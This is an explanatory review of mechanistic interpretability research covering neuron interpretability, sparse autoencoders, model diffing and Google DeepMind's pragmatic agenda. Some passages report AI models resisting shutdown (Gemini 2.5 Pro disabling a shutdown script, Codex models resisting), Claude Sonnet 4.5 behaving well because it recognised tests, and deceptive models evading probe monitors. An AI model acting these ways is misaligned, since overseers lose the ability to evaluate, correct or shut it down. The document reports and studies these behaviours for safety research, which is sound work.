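The scores were mostly poor. Just over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI's post of the same title described most of those neurons as "not very interesting". Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, met the looser standard of having an explanation that accounted for more than half the variation in their activity. Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, add that scores were lower in later layers.

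A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple meaning or that it has one GPT-4 failed to find. The method is more useful for comparing kinds of features, since the same explainer is used for all of them. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* applied OpenAI's procedure to between 40 and 150 features of each kind. Features from a learned sparse dictionary scored higher than both neurons and random directions. The samples were small, but results like this gave people a good reason to train autoencoders instead of studying neurons.

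### The return to neurons

Many researchers still held the standard view at the start of 2026. In January, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) described polysemantic neurons, which have several meanings, as widespread and proposed a team of AI agents to deal with them. In October, Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread its evidence. His idea had started OpenAI's neuron project, and by then he worked at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

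In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata revisited InceptionV1, the image model used in much of the early work that Nanda described in his post on image models. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered coarser concepts, rather than the mixtures of unrelated things that superposition predicts. For example, a single car neuron in a small model corresponded to several neurons for specific kinds of car in a large one.

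Cammarata also withdrew a famous example. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, which they interpreted as the network storing the feature there for later neurons to use. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons.

He estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He thinks most of what looks like polysemanticity comes from neurons growing offshoots during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

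Cammarata calls the percentages a rough pointer because they depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing. They also depend on whether the unit is a neuron or a pole, which is one sign of a neuron's activation. A neuron that means one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two poles with one meaning each. By that count, the shared dimension in the two-feature toy model would look perfectly clean, even though it is the simplest case of superposition. Counting poles is reasonable because the rest of a network can distinguish positive from negative activations, but a high score doesn't rule out superposition.

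In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model that uses only a few of its many blocks of neurons on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. This is evidence against one of Nanda's worries, that models spread important features thinly over many neurons. But the loss is an average over ordinary text, so it could hide a large effect on something rare.

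They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the circuits it was taking part in, and found that most neurons had either one role or one that was far more important than the others. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons and tested them. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but this test is fairly easy to pass, because a broad description like "cutlery" would do almost as well as "fork". In a harder test, a simulation based on the description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from deleting the neuron, though only where it fired strongly. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

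Later that month, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, shifted attention from what makes a neuron fire to what it adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that fires both on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about a Gospel writer. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, though the prompts look unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

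Someone who defines polysemanticity by inputs can accept all this and still call the John neuron polysemantic. The dispute is therefore partly about definitions and partly about how much a person would have to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's deletion test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The share of neurons that had to be kept on each token fell with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number kept was about 20 times as high in the largest model, because it has many more neurons. Even its share was nearly three times the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues had to keep in their one model. Individual neurons may therefore be readable even as the number a person has to read grows with model size.

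testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a different doubt, that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the findings hold for models with unpublished architectures. The same reply recalls that part of the original purpose was to anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations.

For that purpose, the exceptions may matter more than the 90%. In the superposition post, Nanda wrote that if features corresponded to neurons, researchers could in theory show that a model lacked some feature by checking every neuron. A few percent of unexplained neurons, or a rare second meaning in a weak activation, would spoil such a proof. Less ambitious uses of neurons can work without it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text without labelled examples. This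 generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models.

The case for beginning with neurons is much stronger than it was in 2023, and beginners now have better tools for Nanda's neuron problems. The claim that superposition was a mistake is less well supported, because Cammarata's best evidence comes from an image model and the results on language models mainly concern strong activations.

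### Do abilities form suddenly?

In *200 COP in MI: Analysing Training Dynamics*, Nanda predicted that most circuits form in sudden phase transitions, even though a language model's loss usually falls smoothly. He explained the smoothness by averaging. If a thousand circuits each appear abruptly at different times, and each removes a thousandth of the improvable loss, the total looks smooth. Problem 5.31, graded D, is to find evidence for or against this explanation. He cared about the answer partly for safety reasons, because it bears on whether a capacity for deception would appear gradually or all at once.

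Nanda's best example is induction heads, which form in a short period of training and are important enough to leave a visible bump in the loss curve. He and his colleagues found fairly strong evidence of the same pattern in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

In Nanda's work on modular addition, the circuit grew gradually, well before the model's performance jumped. A jump in performance therefore doesn't show that the circuit behind it formed suddenly, so this work supports the prediction less than it first appears to.

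The choice of measure can also produce a jump. Suppose a model's accuracy on each digit of a five-digit answer rises steadily from 50% to 80% and then to 95%. If errors on different digits are independent, its accuracy on whole answers rises from 3% to 33% and then to 77%. Nanda noted that accuracy tends to look sharper than loss, and that a logarithmic time axis makes any change look more sudden. He recommended plotting the data both ways.

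Testing his prediction properly would mean identifying many circuits in a finished model and tracing each one back through copies saved during training. There are about 200 such copies for each of his toy models and 600 for each of a set of GPT-2 models from Stanford. The hard part is finding enough circuits without selecting ones already known to appear suddenly. Without such a sample, the known cases show only that some circuits form abruptly, not that most do.

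### Do game-playing agents plan?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for what it achieves in an environment. Nanda, who called his views on it fairly uninformed, wanted to know whether such agents form plans or only learn useful habits. Problem 8.14 in *200 COP in MI: Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* concerns agents that Guez and colleagues trained with "model-free" methods, which don't give the agent a model of its environment for trying out moves in advance. Guez and colleagues had some evidence that the agents had learned to plan anyway, and Nanda suggested checking this by looking inside a small agent.

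Good play doesn't prove that an agent is planning, because a large enough set of habits may produce the same moves. Behaviour is also ambiguous in another of Nanda's problems, which concerns a simple platform game called CoinRun. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end. When they moved the coin, the agent still played competently but went to the end anyway. Its performance on the training levels could not have shown whether it had learned to pursue the coin or the end of the level.

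The work that most inspired Nanda here was by Tom McGrath and colleagues, who used linear probes on AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. They found many human chess concepts in it, though it was trained without any human games, and many of these concepts appeared suddenly during training. Because AlphaZero's designers built in a search procedure, studying it can't show whether an agent would learn to plan on its own.

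A probe could test whether an agent's activations predict its later moves. Success wouldn't prove that the agent plans, since those moves may be predictable from the current position. Editing the apparent plan and checking whether the agent follows the new one would give stronger evidence.

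## How Nanda's agenda changed at Google DeepMind

Nanda joined DeepMind in 2023. A few months later, the head of its mechanistic interpretability team stepped down, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he ended up taking over without knowing whether he would be any good at it. After that, when he changed his mind, his team's work tended to change too. He had once hoped that the field would completely reverse-engineer models, but by July 2025 he had moved, in Wiblin's summary of their interview, from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal".

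### Better dictionaries

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They hoped to use them to turn any activation into a readable form, which would have made most other interpretability work easier.

Two of their designs changed the penalty that keeps the descriptions short. The usual penalty grows with the strength of each dictionary entry, so it also weakens entries that belong in the description. If the correct strength is 3, minimising the error plus the penalty, (3 − f)² + λf, gives a strength f of 3 − λ/2, which is 2.5 when λ = 1. Gated autoencoders decide separately whether an entry is active and how strong it is, and apply the penalty only to the first decision. JumpReLU autoencoders switch an entry off unless it passes a learned threshold, and their penalty is a fixed amount for each active entry, so the best value of f is 3 again. The team then released Gemma Scope, a set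 of trained autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models, so that other researchers didn't have to train their own.

The team compared designs by measuring how accurately each one rebuilt the activations with a given number of active entries. But nobody could say how much error was acceptable, and a better score didn't always mean a more readable dictionary. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a group from the team that included Nanda, gave an example in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. Some JumpReLU entries fired on more than a tenth of all tokens and often made no sense. The penalty allows this because it depends only on the average number of active entries per token. Two entries that each fire on 10% of tokens get the same penalty as one that fires on 19% and another that fires on 1%. A modified penalty removed most of the overactive entries and left the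 dictionary at least as readable, after weighting entries by how often they fire. But it also made reconstruction slightly worse, so the dictionary scored lower on the usual measure.

### A test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders helped with a task that people outside interpretability cared about. They chose detecting harmful requests, including those that use a jailbreak, which is text meant to get a model to ignore its safety training.

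They used activations from layer 20 of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. The 4,046 training prompts included ordinary instructions, harmful requests (some with one of four jailbreaks), and harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. For unfamiliar data, they took 3,850 prompts from other datasets and added two new jailbreaks and new ways to make harmless prompts look harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capitals.

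The standard tool for this task is a linear probe, which computes w·x + b from the whole activation vector x and flags the prompt if the result is high. The autoencoder version computes the same kind of sum from only *k* dictionary entries. Smith and colleagues expected it to do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful entries should have to rely on the concept itself rather than on the accidental patterns in the training set that a probe with thousands of inputs can fit.

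They found the opposite. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. A probe on a single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training prompts. A probe on about 20 entries fitted them and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

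They also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation, to see how much useful information it had lost.

| | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in score, original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Drop in score, after chat training | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Almost all of the loss is on unfamiliar prompts. With a drop of 0.048, the probe misranks roughly one pair in 20, instead of about one in 1,000.

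The reason for this is less clear. The dictionary may lack some of the concepts involved, or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Smith and colleagues became unsure whether even a perfect autoencoder should beat a linear probe here. They described the result as disheartening but not enough on its own to make them change direction.

Other groups had reported similarly disappointing results when using sparse autoencoders to steer models or make them forget things. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), which Nanda also co-authored, compared probes across many datasets and found that those using sparse autoencoders rarely performed best. The exceptions were mainly cases where data was scarce or many labels were wrong. Given all these results, the DeepMind team gave fundamental work on sparse autoencoders lower priority. They kept the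 autoencoders as a tool, but guessed that the field as a whole had put too much effort into them.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

The best defence of sparse autoencoders is that a probe can only detect what someone has already thought to label. In the harmful-request study, one of the dictionary entries that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for punctuation. Smith and colleagues fixed the data. This also helped the linear probes, which ultimately performed best. Smith and colleagues doubted they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone, although Kantamneni and colleagues did something similar by reading the texts to which a linear probe gave its highest scores.

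A more impressive case came from a project that Nanda's team supervised on why models make things up. Two junior researchers, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, accidentally found dictionary entries that seemed to fire depending on whether the model could recall facts about a person or thing. When they turned these entries up or down, the model made up answers to questions it would otherwise have declined, or replied that it didn't know the answers to easy ones.

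Later evidence gave less support to the idea that the dictionaries contain a model's true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at ICML 2026, tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial data whose real features were known. Three recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder that misses so many features can still reveal something useful and unexpected, but its failure to find a feature is very weak evidence that the feature is absent.

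### The pragmatic programme

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team set out a new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and invited others to join. The team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering and now prioritized helping artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI means AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks.

A focused project in this style starts with an account of how the work could help. The researchers then choose a stepping-stone goal, which they call a North Star, and a proxy task that lets them measure progress toward it on today's models. They test a proxy task by asking whether success on it would convince them that they were closer to the goal.

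Their main example comes from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. On Anthropic's existing tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but largely because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Lindsey's team estimated a direction for "this is a test" from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations:

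v = a(test) − a(real)

x′ = x − αv

Here a(test) and a(real) are the activations on the two prompts, and α sets the strength of the edit. With the edit, the rate of misaligned behaviour was about 8%.

For Nanda's team, the North Star is to stop future models from acting differently when they are being tested, and suppressing this behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 is the proxy task. The obvious alternative, writing more realistic tests, is hard, partly because the model can recognise text written by a language model. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple subtraction, despite years of work on them, and Lindsey's team didn't need to understand most of what was happening inside Sonnet.

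The direction in this example might contain something related to misbehaviour, and subtracting it could then cause the misconduct it seems to reveal. Nanda's team doubted this but listed it as something to check. The work began with curiosity about what would happen if the model thought it was in real use, and Lindsey finds objective tasks more useful for checking an idea at the end than for guiding the research. So the example is better evidence for simple methods than for choosing a proxy task at the start.

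The team's work on shutdown shows why they try the simplest method first. In one setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving maths problems. The team read its written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to study the model's internals. However, the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that clarification.

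The team still allows research driven by curiosity, but with a time limit. It aims for two weeks of free exploration, after which the researchers must find a proxy task that confirms their insight or move on. They may extend the limit once. Some team members disagreed about how far to favour this approach over basic science.

### What the team now wants to study

Google DeepMind's companion piece, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, turns this into research areas. One is working out whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or confused. Another is monitoring models with probes, which takes little extra compute because probes reuse calculations the model has already done. The team deliberately chose uses that don't require a complete explanation of a model. In 2022 Nanda had imagined checking every neuron to show that a model lacked some feature, but now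 he and his colleagues wanted enough evidence to explain a single suspicious act.

They thought researchers had badly neglected reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Circuit methods usually explain one pass through the network. A model with 50 layers can do about 100 steps in sequence in one pass, but about 100,000 over a 1,000-token chain of thought, because each new token feeds back into the first layer. The final answer may just copy a line written much earlier.

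One partial solution treats each sentence as a unit. A researcher restarts the model many times from just before a sentence and from just after it. If the model reaches the right answer in 40 of 100 runs from before the sentence and 80 of 100 from after it, that sentence probably mattered.

### How this differs from the 2022 list

| | The 2022 list | The agenda by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Pick something exciting and tractable | Work back from a safety goal, or explore a promising setting for a limited time |
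| Success | A well-tested explanation; for beginners, learning a lot | A result on a proxy task, compared with simpler methods where the aim is a better method |
| Models | Mostly toy models and small language models | Mostly current large models, especially reasoning models |
| A beginner's first project | A graded problem, often lasting days or weeks | A throwaway project lasting one to five days |

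Nanda's biggest reversal is over small models. The pragmatic programme sets a higher bar for projects on toy models or GPT-2 Small because their quirks may not carry over. In his 2025 advice to newcomers, Nanda counted research on small algorithmic models among the field's past fads, and named his own work on modular addition as an example. He made a similar criticism of finding circuits by patching, because researchers rarely had an obvious next step after identifying the parts involved. The categories for these two kinds of work in "200 Concrete Open Problems" have 71 of the tracker's 339 rows.

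Nanda's advice to beginners changed less. He still told them to learn activation patching, and GPT-2 Small was still a reasonable model to practise on. He suggested spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects, such as repeating a published result on a newer model or finding the secret word that a researcher has trained a model to hide. Only after that should they worry much about novelty, working in sprints of one or two weeks and dropping each project unless it was going very well. In 2022 he had worried about beginners who took getting stuck as a sign of failure, and he now also wanted them to get good at giving up on projects.

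The multi-author *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which appeared in a journal in September 2025, differs from either in that Sharkey and colleagues wrote it as a review for researchers, without difficulty grades or starter projects. They covered practical applications and also gave a lot of space to the older programme of splitting a network into parts, describing each part and checking the descriptions. Nanda's co-authors included Lindsey and Stephen Casper, who had criticised the field's reliance on toy tasks in 2023. Nanda recommended the review to newcomers as an overview of the field, but warned them that its contributors had strong and conflicting opinions.

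### Comparing two versions of a model

One of the tooling problems from 2022, comparing two versions of a model, has become its own research area, now called model diffing. The name comes from the "diff" programs that show programmers which lines of code have changed. Anthropic compares it to reviewing a software update, where a programmer would check 50 new lines rather than reread a million.

For example, two researchers supervised by Nanda's team, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. They measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token. Most of the large differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could continue fairly well by itself. They then let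 the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which suggests that training taught the model when to use a skill it largely had already.

Simple methods have done well here too. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), with Nanda as a co-author, studied models that had received extra training on one narrow subject. The researchers could identify the subject from the change in the models' activations on just the first few tokens of random, unrelated text. This helps auditors, but it also means that when researchers plant a hidden goal in a model this way to test their methods, finding it may be much easier than finding a goal that arose naturally.

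### The case for complete understanding

Four days after the team's companion piece came out, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published a defence of the older goal of fully understanding models. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) compared pragmatic methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. He also argued that future AI will probably be very different from current models, and that someone who doesn't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working.

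A commenter on Gao's post argued that if developers use a probe to catch deception and then discard or retrain the models it catches, they favour models whose deception the probe misses, so the probe becomes less useful the more they rely on it. A deeper understanding of the model might let them find and fix the cause of the deception. The same worry applies to the Sonnet example, since subtracting a direction helps only while the model represents its suspicions along that direction.

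Gao could also point to progress. The circuit for the names task in GPT-2 Small has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, 1,664 in total, and doesn't explain the MLP layers. His group trained models with very few connections and explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But these were new models built to be readable, and randomly chosen parts of them were much harder to interpret than the parts in the chosen circuits. Gao acknowledged that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding.

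One reply questioned whether the goal makes sense. To answer every question about a model with certainty, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in it, and a large model contains far too much detail for that. If Gao would accept less than certainty, it's hard to distinguish ambitious work from pragmatic work.

Others objected to planning research around its expected usefulness. Richard Ngo, commenting on the DeepMind post, asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the benefits of their theories before inventing them. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from less dramatic steps. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, compared pragmatic interpretability to making spectacles in Venice around 1600. The spectacles were enormously useful, but pointing the same glass at the sky took Galileo's curiosity.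 A reader objected that Galileo wasn't just idly curious and had long been thinking about the great scientific questions of his day. Bau agreed and revised the story, which brings it closer to the DeepMind team's advice to explore where discoveries seem likely.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a problem with the scoring. Methods that look inside a model take a lot of resources, yet they have to outperform less demanding methods that don't. Work therefore survives if it wins this comparison, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

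The DeepMind team conceded much of this. They accepted that the most important discoveries might come from undirected work and wanted some of the field to keep doing it. But they thought the next researcher to choose a project was already too likely to choose by curiosity. This is a guess about the balance of the field, which they admitted was hard to check. They have better evidence than Gao on current models, where simple methods have solved real problems. Gao's argument is stronger for future models that hide what they are doing, but no one has yet fully explained even a small language model.

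### After the change of course

The team was still working on sparse autoencoders, and announced Gemma Scope 2 on 22 December 2025, three weeks after setting out the pragmatic programme. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026), which Nanda and his DeepMind colleague Arthur Conmy co-wrote, soon compared sparse autoencoders with a simpler alternative again. It tested methods for finding unexpected differences in how two models behave. Some of these use sparse autoencoders, while others have a language model describe the differences in words. The simpler methods were competitive with those that use sparse autoencoders.

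Google DeepMind's companion piece had also singled out a newer kind of tool, in which researchers train a model to take in activations and describe them in plain language. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* points out that such a tool can make up the thoughts it attributes to a model. Anyone who used one to monitor a model would need to check its descriptions against other evidence.
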